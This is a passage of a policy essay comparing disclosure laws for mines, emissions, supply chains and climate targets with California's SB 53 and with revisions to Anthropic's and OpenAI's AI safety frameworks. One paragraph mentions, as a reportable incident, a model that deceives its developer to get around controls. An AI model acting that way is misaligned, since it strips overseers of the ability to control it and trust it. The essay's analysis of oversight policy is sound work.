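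Managers seem to have acted on these comparisons partly because they expected new climate laws. The cuts were larger in states whose senators favored climate action. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the public. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he wrote that investor scrutiny might still matter for a rule that put emissions into securities filings.

Tomar found no significant reduction during the private phase. This is an unfavorable precedent for SB 53's confidential incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk. The evidence for this finding is weaker than for the main result, because Tomar had to estimate emissions for the years before measurement began. Facilities may also have needed a couple of years to plan and install better equipment, so some of the later fall may have come from measuring emissions rather than publishing them. But only public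 figures predicted the cuts, which suggests that publication mattered.

Penalties and audits do not seem to have caused the result. The EPA could fine a facility up to $37,500 a day but had taken no enforcement action by the time of the study. Facilities certified their own reports, and the agency checked them electronically for errors.

### California's supply-chain law

The California Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010 is the closest of these precedents in form. It requires large retailers and manufacturers to describe on their websites what they do, if anything, to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their supply chains. A company that does nothing can satisfy the law by saying so. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, by asking a court to order a company to comply.

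Guoman She of HKU Business School found that companies covered by the law checked their suppliers more, and that the suppliers' human-rights performance improved. The effects were stronger for companies under more pressure from campaign groups and socially conscious shareholders. The study is the best evidence in this section that narrative disclosure can change conduct, even with weak enforcement.

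The forced-labor evidence is less solid than the mine and emissions evidence because the outcome is harder to measure. No agency inspects the world's factories for forced labor as MSHA inspects American mines, and abuses that a supplier hides look like improvement. The law also covers only large companies doing business in California, which campaigners may have been watching more closely anyway. It also had help from outside groups that already cared about the subject and could name specific suppliers. AI safety has such groups, but they can't inspect a developer's internal systems as a campaigner can sometimes visit a factory.

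### Countable outcomes and AI safety

The mine and emissions rules both require companies to report a countable outcome in a fixed format, and the figures can be checked against a source outside the annual report. In a 2019 filing reproduced in Docoh's *Mine Safety Disclosure*, one company noted that its figures might not match MSHA's public database. The table compares these rules with two of SB 53's documents.

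| Feature | Mine-safety reports | Emissions reports | SB 53 framework | SB 53 incident report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable outcome | Violations and orders at each mine | Tons of greenhouse gas | None required | Incidents, though most kinds should be very rare |
| Fixed format | Yes | Yes | Ten topics, but no common measures | A few basic facts and a short description |
| Outside check | Government inspectors' records | Verified register in Europe; electronic checks by the EPA | None required | None required |
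| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes, with redactions | No |

The framework has the least in common with the successful rules. It contains plans, and comparing this year's plan with last year's doesn't show whether the models have become safer. Researchers can count promises or named evaluators, but a developer can increase those counts without reducing any risk.

Incident reports look more promising because they concern events. Under SB 53, however, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe, so the usual count should be zero. The main exception is when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. These incidents may be more common, but the developer has to detect them and decide whether they qualify, and a developer that monitors its models less will find fewer. Mine owners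 can't lower their citations by monitoring less because the inspectors work for the government.

The public will not be able to compare developers on these reports either. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary from 2027, but the information will be anonymized and combined. An industry-wide total can't embarrass any one company or show a developer whether it is doing worse than its competitors.

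Comparison with competitors could also make AI developers less careful. A cement maker often saves fuel by copying a cleaner rival, but a developer that copies a more careful rival usually spends more on testing and releases its models later. Copying a less careful rival saves money. The facilities in Tomar's study moved toward their cleaner peers partly because they feared new laws. Developers would probably need a similar reason to copy the strictest framework instead of the loosest.

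The transparency reports that accompany new models could come closest to the mine-safety format. California could require each report to state how many days outside evaluators had with the model, how many attempts to bypass its safeguards succeeded in a standard test, and how many serious problems remained at release. The evaluators could confirm the figures. Developers might then tune their models to the test, much as British companies seem to have moved emissions to their suppliers, so the state would have to revise the test regularly.

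The mine study suggests having listed developers repeat those figures in their SEC filings, where investors might pay more attention to them than on a developer's website. *Identification and generalizability in accounting research* (Glaeser and Guay, 2017) discusses when a filing spreads information further and how far the mine result generalizes. A filing could bring more new readers to facts on an obscure government website than to a safety report on a leading AI model, which journalists may cover the day it appears.

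### Limits of the comparisons

A change in companies' conduct may not benefit society, as Christensen points out in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Issues to Consider before Mandating ESG Disclosures through Securities Regulation* (2022). Listed companies may avoid dangerous mines and leave them to private or foreign owners, whose safety records may be no better. He also argues that regulators should compare disclosure with more direct tools, such as a carbon tax, which would apply to every emitter. Woody likewise objects that the mine rule can't make mining safe while it excludes companies that don't file with the SEC. SB 53 has a similar gap, since a developer can train a very capable model but have too little revenue to be required to publish a framework.

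A fall in ordinary injuries also does not show that a disaster has become less likely. The Baker panel found that, before the Texas City explosion, BP had mistakenly treated its improving injury rate as evidence that its refineries were safe from major accidents. Researchers can detect a change of 8 or 13 percent in injuries or emissions because these happen every year at thousands of sites, but they could not detect a similar change in the chance of an AI catastrophe.

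The mine and emissions studies also measured results, so they can't show whether a disclosure duty makes firms keep their published commitments. A company could have cut its emissions after 2013 while missing or dropping its own climate target, or met a weak target without cutting much.

Researchers will struggle to apply the same method to SB 53. Only a handful of companies have to publish frameworks, and smaller developers differ from them in too many ways to make a good comparison group. New York's law won't help much, since it will cover largely the same companies. A simple before-and-after comparison would also be unreliable, because the models, their risks and the available tests have changed quickly since the law took effect.

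## The record of climate targets and climate disclosure rules

By the end of 2022, 3,904 companies had set targets to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. Most did so voluntarily, as American AI developers did with their first safety frameworks. Governments then began to require companies to report on emissions and climate plans. Many early targets have now fallen due, so researchers can check whether companies met them. The emissions studies did not check this.

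### Targets that fell due in 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020. The data came from CDP, a nonprofit whose annual questionnaire asks companies whether they had an active emissions target and how much progress they had made. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought.

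A target counted as missed if the company reported on it to the end without reaching it. It counted as "disappeared" if the company stopped mentioning the unmet target before then but still answered CDP's other questions.

| Outcome | Companies | Share | Issued a press release about the outcome | Received news coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 61% | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8% | 0 | 3 |
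| Disappeared | 320 | 31% | 0 | 0 |

Some disappearances were harmless because the company had replaced its target with a more ambitious one for a later year. As a group, the 320 companies whose targets disappeared cut their emissions about as much as the companies that met their targets. But some of the 320 had set targets for total emissions, which the researchers could check against the emissions the companies later disclosed. Of these, 63 percent would have missed their targets. If the same was true of all 320, about 200 companies dropped a target they were going to miss, more than twice as many as the 88 that visibly missed one. The pandemic explains little of this, since only 15 percent of the disappearances happened in 2020.

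Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, Finland's national airline. When 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements did not mention its target for that year. The company had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045, so anyone who read only the latest documents would have thought it ambitious.

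The missed targets drew little attention. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 of these companies acknowledged the failure, and 16 did so in plain words such as "missed". Journalists covered three of the failures, all at companies that had admitted them. The researchers found no significant effect of a missed target on share prices, environmental ratings, the tone of news coverage or the number of shareholder proposals. Yet companies' ratings and news coverage had improved when they first announced their targets.

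Headlines reported the missed targets of two of the three companies in the news, Kraft Heinz and FedEx. Over roughly the next two weeks, Kraft Heinz's shares did about 6 percent worse than expected and FedEx's about 4 percent worse. Both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but if publicity causes the harm, a company that admits a failure is worse off than one that deletes the target.

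Companies that choose to set targets and answer CDP's questions are not typical. Those with 2020 targets had better environmental records than other companies that reported to CDP, so the results may make business as a whole look better than it is.

BP, by contrast, weakened its best-known climate target publicly. In 2020 it said it would cut its oil and gas production by 40 percent by 2030. In February 2023 it reduced the planned cut to 25 percent, and in February 2025 it abandoned the cut and said it would increase production. BP announced and explained both changes, which is roughly what SB 53 requires of an AI developer. But publicity protects a commitment only if the people a company listens to want it kept, and some of BP's investors had been pressing it to produce more oil.

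### Vague targets and quiet companies

In Jiang and colleagues' sample, 34 percent of companies' targets disappeared in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, compared with 22 percent elsewhere, even though a mandate might be expected to make targets harder to drop. The researchers suggest that a visible failure may do companies more harm in these countries, so companies prefer to let a target vanish. They also raise the possibility that companies elsewhere report their success less accurately, which would make their record look better than it is.

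The comparison suggests that a general duty to disclose is not enough to keep companies reporting on a particular promise. It does not show that the mandates caused the disappearances. Countries with and without such rules differ in many ways, and most environmental disclosure rules did not require a company to account for an old target. Fewer targets disappeared at companies that received more news coverage about their emissions, and in countries with a freer press.

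Companies can also keep a commitment but leave it vague. Julia Bingler and three colleagues trained a language model to find climate commitments in annual reports and measured the share that were unspecific, which they called a "cheap talk" index. The share was higher among companies that had publicly endorsed a well-known voluntary standard for climate disclosure and lower among those that investors had singled out for pressure. A later review found most plans for reaching climate targets unconvincing, according to Insurance Journal's *Most Corporate Climate Transition Plans Aren’t Credible, Study Finds* (2025). Many companies had set targets for 2050, but more had either no long-term target or one that covered only part of the emissions their products cause.

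Other companies have kept their targets but stopped talking about them. DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025* describes a "silent majority" that continues its climate work while a few companies withdraw in public. The evidence for this is thin, since a company that says little is hard to study. The number of public commitments has still kept rising. DevelopmentAid reports that 14.2 percent of listed companies had targets validated by an independent body, the Science Based Targets initiative, up from 9.3 percent in 2024. Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* also found that net-zero targets increased despite political opposition, and that rollbacks "remain the exception". Most companies seem to find a target worth having, at least while the deadline is decades away.

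### The SEC's climate rule

American securities law can require a company to discuss climate change under general rules that do not mention it. In 2010 the SEC published guidance on when these rules, such as those on risk factors and legal proceedings, might apply to climate change. Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) explains that companies must still disclose material climate matters under these rules. However, the rules do not separately require a company to report each year on a climate target.

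In March 2024 the SEC adopted a rule that would have required a company to disclose any climate target that had materially affected its business or finances, or was reasonably likely to. The company would have had to describe what the target covered, its deadline and the baseline for measuring progress, and then report its progress every year. The rule also addressed transition plans, which are strategies for adapting a business to a lower-carbon economy. A company that had adopted one to manage a material risk would have had to describe it and report each year on what it had done to carry it out.

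This rule would have made it harder for a company to quietly drop a material target, and Jiang and colleagues cite the targets that disappeared as support for the rule. The rule also extended the 1995 act's safe harbor to statements about targets and transition plans, except for historical facts such as last year's emissions.

But the rule gave companies a reason not to set targets. A company without a target would have had no progress to report, so it would have avoided the extra work and the risk of embarrassment. The safe harbor reduced the threat of lawsuits but not the risk of embarrassment. Nobody knows how many companies would have avoided setting targets for this reason, because the rule never took effect.

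SB 53 doesn't give the largest AI developers this option, because it requires them to publish a framework. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish one, but the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to them too, so a cautious lawyer might advise them not to do so voluntarily.

The SEC suspended its climate disclosure rule on April 4, 2024, less than a month after adopting it, while companies and states challenged it in court. On March 27, 2025, under new leadership, the agency decided to stop defending the rule, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026). In September 2025, the appeals court hearing the challenge kept the case on hold and said the SEC was responsible for deciding whether to rescind, change or defend the rule, as Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Rescind the Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports.

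On May 29, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the whole rule, which it now called a "dramatic overreach" of its authority. Debevoise's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026) says the agency could finalize the rescission after the public comment period ended on August 3. Cooley's *SEC Proposes to Rescind 2024 Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) notes that rescission should not change what companies file, since they never had to follow the rule.

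When the SEC (2026) announced the proposal, it said disclosure duties should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior". By that standard, the safer mines and lower emissions that economists have found after disclosure rules took effect would count against those rules, or at least fall outside the agency's job. California would have less reason to object to such effects, because it wrote SB 53 partly to influence how developers behave.

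The European Union has also scaled back its climate rules. In April 2025, it postponed its sustainability-reporting law by two years for most companies that had not yet started reporting. In December, its lawmakers agreed to limit that law to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover, and to drop a separate requirement that large companies adopt a climate transition plan.

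### California's two climate laws

California passed two climate disclosure laws in 2023. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion to report their direct emissions (Scope 1) and the emissions from the energy they buy (Scope 2). From 2027 they were also to report other indirect emissions, such as those of their suppliers and customers (Scope 3). SB 261 requires companies with revenue above $500 million to report every two years on how climate change threatens their finances. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports the court's estimate that roughly 1,971 companies fall under SB 253 and 2,675 under SB 261.

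The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued. Opponents complained of the cost (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*), but the central issue in the appeal was free speech. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025), the groups argued that the laws forced companies to make "ideological" and "judgment-laden" statements on a contested policy. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented them, stresses that SB 261 covered even companies that had never spoken publicly about the climate.

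California's lawyer replied that the laws only gave investors useful information and standardized what many companies already published voluntarily, according to Foley & Lardner's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Challenge to California Climate Disclosure Laws*.

### When a disclosure law compels speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that judges apply to disclosure laws:

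- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual test for a law that dictates what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review**, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". The law must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass.

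The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether a judge sees a required statement as commercial fact or opinion. The best-known securities case on this question is *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*. In 2010 Congress told listed companies to investigate whether their products contained minerals that financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some then had to state, in a report and on their websites, that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

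In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the duty to make that statement, and it reached the same result on rehearing in 2015. The majority thought the requirement forced companies to describe their own products as morally tainted. The dissenting judge replied that the required phrase had a precise legal definition, so a company that used it was reporting a fact and could add its own explanation. The court left the rest of the reporting duty in place, so companies could still be required to say where they got their minerals.

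The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in its November 9, 2026 ruling on California's climate laws. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that a divided panel let the state enforce the Scope 1 and Scope 2 requirements. The majority compared the required emissions figures to product warnings for investors, since high emissions may mean lower returns. It noted that companies did not have to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. It also rejected the argument that California should have estimated the emissions itself.

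Scope 3 concerns other companies' activities, so the majority did not regard it as commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to collect the data from suppliers or use industry averages, and the court found neither accurate enough to justify the duty. SB 261 also failed. To write a climate-risk report, a company must predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and judge how climate change should affect its strategy. The court held that this was a matter of opinion on a contested political subject.

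Evidence about whether disclosure reduces emissions helped decide the case. The majority credited studies showing that mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting had cut emissions by about 7 or 8 percent, close to the results of the British and American studies described earlier. California had no such evidence for Scope 3 and failed to show that SB 261 would reduce emissions. If a court applied intermediate scrutiny to SB 53, California would have to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest. So few companies publish frameworks that a comparable study may never be possible. The state might do better to argue that the law informs the public, since that doesn't require proof that models became safer.

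The ruling also makes light-touch laws look riskier in one respect. One reason SB 261 failed was that California could have regulated emissions directly, which would not have compelled anyone to speak. A law that only required developers to run certain safety tests would avoid much of the compelled-speech problem, though it would interfere more with their business.

The Ninth Circuit decided only whether to block the laws while the lawsuit continues, so the trial court could still reach a different conclusion. The trial court must also decide whether the Scope 3 requirement is severable, meaning the rest of SB 253 can stand without it. If it isn't, the emissions reports that the Ninth Circuit allowed could also be blocked.

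### A duty to give reasons

SB 53's duty to justify a material change is harder to defend than its duty to publish the new text, because a reason is closer to an opinion. The biggest obstacle in California is the Ninth Circuit's decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). X had challenged a state law that required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how they handled such content. The court held that the state probably could not require these reports. It accepted that a platform's existing policies might be commercial speech, but wrote that a company's "opinions about and reasons for those policies are different in character and kind".

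A developer could quote that sentence against SB 53 almost unchanged. California would answer that the court was discussing hate speech and other intensely political topics, and that how a company defines such a topic reveals its politics. The court also declined to decide whether the state could require platforms to describe changes to their terms of service. That requirement resembles SB 53's requirement to publish a modified framework, except that SB 53 also requires the developer to give reasons for the change.

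The state's best precedent comes from the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In May 2023 the SEC required companies that bought back their own shares to report the daily purchases and explain why they made them (Posner, 2023, *Fifth Circuit grants Chamber’s petition for review of buyback rule*). The US Chamber of Commerce argued that requiring companies to give reasons was compelled speech. The judges disagreed in *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC*, according to CCH. They relied on the court's earlier decision that a law requiring social media platforms to explain why they had removed content called only for factual information, JD Supra reports.

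This precedent is weaker than it looks because the Supreme Court has since overturned the decision about platforms on other grounds, and the Fifth Circuit's rulings don't bind judges in California. The Fifth Circuit also struck down the buyback rule, finding that the SEC had not properly answered criticism or analyzed the costs and benefits. Mayer Brown's *SEC’s Buyback Rule Setback May Foreshadow the Fate of Its Climate Rule* suggests that information about buybacks may count as factual and uncontroversial in a way that climate information does not. Information about catastrophic AI risk is arguably closer to climate information in this respect.

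AI developers have already begun to challenge disclosure laws on free-speech grounds. xAI sued to block AB 2013, California's law on training data. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal let the law stand for now because he thought it probably covered commercial speech. According to Reason (2026), he relied on precedents that allow the government to require disclosures relevant to an "actual or potential" transaction. A list of data sources can help a customer choose between models. But Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* test, and warned that xAI might still win. The company has appealed.

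Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask for facts rather than judgments, tie those facts to the company's products, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. They also describe a Ninth Circuit decision blocking a law that made online services report risks to children and their plans to reduce those risks, because it required businesses "to opine on" harmful content. An AI framework also describes risks and mitigations, but SB 53 concerns mass deaths and huge property losses rather than exposure to offensive material.

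The table applies these rulings to SB 53. The assessments are predictions, since they extend rulings on other laws.

| What SB 53 requires | Closest ruling | Likely exposure to a speech challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Report which outside evaluators took part in testing a model, and how much | Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Low, because these are facts about the company's own product |
| Publish the current framework | *X Corp.*, on existing policies | Fairly low where it describes what the developer does, higher where it has to assess future risks |
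| Summarize assessments of catastrophic risk | SB 261; the law on risks to children | Higher, because the assessments are predictions on a disputed subject |
| Publish a modified framework | *X Corp.*, which left a similar duty undecided | Fairly low |
| Justify the modification | *X Corp.* against the state; the buyback case in its favor | Uncertain |

A court could uphold the duty to justify by reading it narrowly. "We replaced this test because our newest models all pass it" is a fact about the company's decision, much like a reason for buying back shares, whereas "We now think this danger is exaggerated" is an opinion. If any truthful statement of the company's reason were enough, the law would probably compel little opinion. But a developer could then comply by writing only that it had updated its framework to reflect experience, so the reading that best protects the law in court would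 also be the least informative for readers.

Losing the developer's justification for changing its framework would matter less than losing the modified text. British companies often gave uninformative reasons for departing from their governance code, and readers who have both versions of a framework can at least see what changed. If the court found the duty to justify changes severable from the duty to publish them, the developer would still have to publish its new framework.

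### Rules withdrawn before anyone could study them

Researchers have learned very little from the American rules that came closest to governing climate promises. The SEC suspended its 2024 rule before any company had to report on a target. *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) explains that the Ninth Circuit put SB 261 on hold on November 18, 2025, about six weeks before thousands of companies had to publish their first reports. Only SB 253 has reached its first deadline, on November 10, 2026, and its reports cover emissions instead of promises.

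No one can therefore show whether these rules would have made companies keep their targets, as supporters argue, or stop setting them, as critics argue. Some companies may have changed their plans because they expected the rules, but any such change is hard to separate from the effects of shifts in politics and energy prices over the same years. Companies still bore the costs of preparing for disclosures that were never made.

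SB 53 has lasted longer than the SEC's rule did, and developers have published frameworks under it. If a court or legislature later removes the duty to publish them, the existing frameworks will still be useful as long as someone keeps copies. The climate record depends on CDP, which asked companies about their targets every year but had no legal power to make them answer. Because the questions stayed much the same, researchers could notice when an answer was missing. A nonprofit could do the same for AI by listing each developer's commitments and asking every year what happened to each one, including those that no longer appear in the framework.

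## Revisions to AI safety frameworks since disclosure became mandatory

Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic has revised its main safety policy at least five times. OpenAI has published a new framework for the law and begun to rewrite its older one. The securities record suggests that developers will loosen commitments that become expensive and that readers will overlook some of the changes. But developers were already revising their frameworks before the law applied, so a fair test of this prediction has to start with the frameworks as they stood before it took effect.

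### Frameworks before the law

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers at SaferAI that first appeared in December 2025, scores the frameworks of twelve developers. The figures below come from a later version, which still scores Anthropic's 2025 policy.

The researchers adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the developer states the maximum risk it will accept. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (the highest standard), and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". They then calculated a weighted average for each of four areas, which count equally toward the overall score.

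| Developer | Overall | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

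The last row shows what a developer would score if it copied the strongest commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. That score would be triple the median. Low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, since older industries had decades to develop their practices. But all twelve developers scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and most used vague phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions like pausing development. Vague language in a framework published under SB 53 may not be a result of the law.

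The study measures what developers wrote, not what they did or how good their tests were. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without the usual report on its tests, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Rankings also depend on the method. SaferAI ranked Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta made more explicit commitments, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

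Several developers had loosened their commitments before the law applied. In April 2025 OpenAI issued version 2 of its voluntary safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. According to Fortune (2025), it would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. By then, Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

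Anthropic's changes were smaller. In its policy's change history, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the short deadline encouraged rushed testing. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, and later that month it first applied the standard to a model. Each change made a commitment easier to keep just as it was becoming inconvenient, though Anthropic published reasons for both, and they may be good ones.

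### Changes since January 2026

The table lists changes at Anthropic and OpenAI, based mainly on the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and on OpenAI's announcements. It doesn't cover Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The last column is a judgment based on the texts.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Main changes | Published explanation | Effect on commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
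| February 24 | Anthropic's scaling policy, 3.0 | Drops the general commitment to pause; adds regular risk reports and a list of safety goals | Long blog post; the changelog only links to it | Looser on pausing and future security, tighter on reporting |
| April 2 | Version 3.1 | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research; confirms that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Changelog with reasons, and a marked-up copy | Mostly clarification, but the threshold moves |
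| April 29 | Version 3.2 | Lets Anthropic's oversight trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Changelog without reasons, and a marked-up copy | Tighter |
| May 26 | Version 3.3 | Redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Changelog with a brief reason, and a marked-up copy | Mixed |
| May 28 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | First version, written for California and the EU | Announcement | New document |
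| July 8 | Version 3.4 | Redefines the research threshold again; changes who sees full risk reports | Changelog with reasons | Mixed |

OpenAI may be the next company to revise its voluntary framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting the framework after a model called Astra came close to the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was also introducing monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 percent. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to cross the threshold. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework. The timing resembles Anthropic's, since OpenAI began revising its rules for critical models when it was about to have one. But the compute-intensive new monitoring suggests that OpenAI may be adding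 safeguards as well as reconsidering its promises.

### Binding and voluntary frameworks

Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 for SB 53, and it calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary (Anthropic, 2026). The law's duties to follow the framework and justify material changes therefore apply to the compliance framework, not to the better-known policy in the table.

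OpenAI has made the same division. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but offers California the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its frontier AI framework. The two highest-scoring developers in the SaferAI study therefore both keep a legal document and a separate voluntary one.

A cautious developer has a legal reason to keep its more difficult goals out of the binding document, but keeping separate documents can also reflect differences in scope. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as human extinction, whereas SB 53's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. OpenAI applies its voluntary policy to models regardless of how much computing was used to train them, although that amount determines whether SB 53 covers a model.

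OpenAI's legal framework may not be completely separate from its voluntary Preparedness Framework, because it refers readers to an appendix of that document for more detail on how the company governs releases. Internal governance is one of the ten topics the statute requires a framework to cover, so California could argue that the appendix is part of the binding framework. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers the voluntary documents.

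The companies' legally required frameworks cover some dangers that they had dropped from their voluntary ones. In February, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons and cyberattacks from its scaling policy, but its compliance framework covers all of them. In 2025, OpenAI said it would deal with political uses of its models through its terms of service, but its legal framework lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as a category of risk. The company calls its approach to this risk exploratory and sets no thresholds. The law is probably part of the reason for this coverage, since OpenAI says it designed the document to meet baseline legal requirements. Some of that influence comes from European law, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation.

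OpenAI's legal framework also makes a firm commitment that leaves the company wide discretion. If the remaining risk from a model exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI won't release it without further safeguards. But the company decides what is acceptable through a "holistic judgment", and although it defines three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, it doesn't list the safeguards each tier requires. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that OpenAI had broken this commitment unless the company had itself concluded that a risk was unacceptable and released the model anyway. The company also says it "may" consult outside experts, so it could consult none and still comply.

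OpenAI promises a changelog with justifications for "material updates" to this framework within 30 days. This closely follows the statute, which also leaves "material" undefined. OpenAI's legal department oversees the process.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 as a set of conditional promises. If a model could help someone with basic scientific training build a biological weapon, for example, the company would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL).

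In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. If a model needed the third level of safeguards (ASL-3) and Anthropic couldn't apply them immediately, it would use temporary measures that were just as strong. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which safeguards were missing. For any new model at least as capable, the policy stated, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

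A footnote made an exception for cases where another developer was about to cross a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that situation. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 version had allowed lower safeguards only in an extreme emergency.

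Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a foreign government from stealing a model, became recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI research, but only under certain conditions.

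The table compares what each version of the policy requires if Anthropic has such a model and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

| Situation | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a similar model | Restrict or pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay until it can make the argument or loses its lead |
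| Strong evidence that every close rival has contained the risk | Restrict or pause | Delay until its safeguards match theirs |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Restrict or pause, unless it uses the exception and says so | No duty to delay, but a duty to explain its decision in a risk report |
| Not enough evidence about rivals | Restrict or pause | No duty to delay |

The last row may matter most, because Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether the conditions apply. The old policy kept the restrictions in place when Anthropic was uncertain about competitors, whereas the new one lets it proceed.

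### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' reply

Anthropic mainly argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because less careful developers who continued would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds several practical reasons. It found its capability thresholds harder to apply than expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which makes it hard to argue that they are safe but doesn't show that they are dangerous. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments have also acted slowly. Some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible for one company to implement alone, since the research organization RAND describes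 security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would "undermine the intended spirit of the RSP". That option would have been much closer to the diluted ethics codes in *Placebo Ethics*, because the pause commitment would have stayed in the text without ever requiring a pause.

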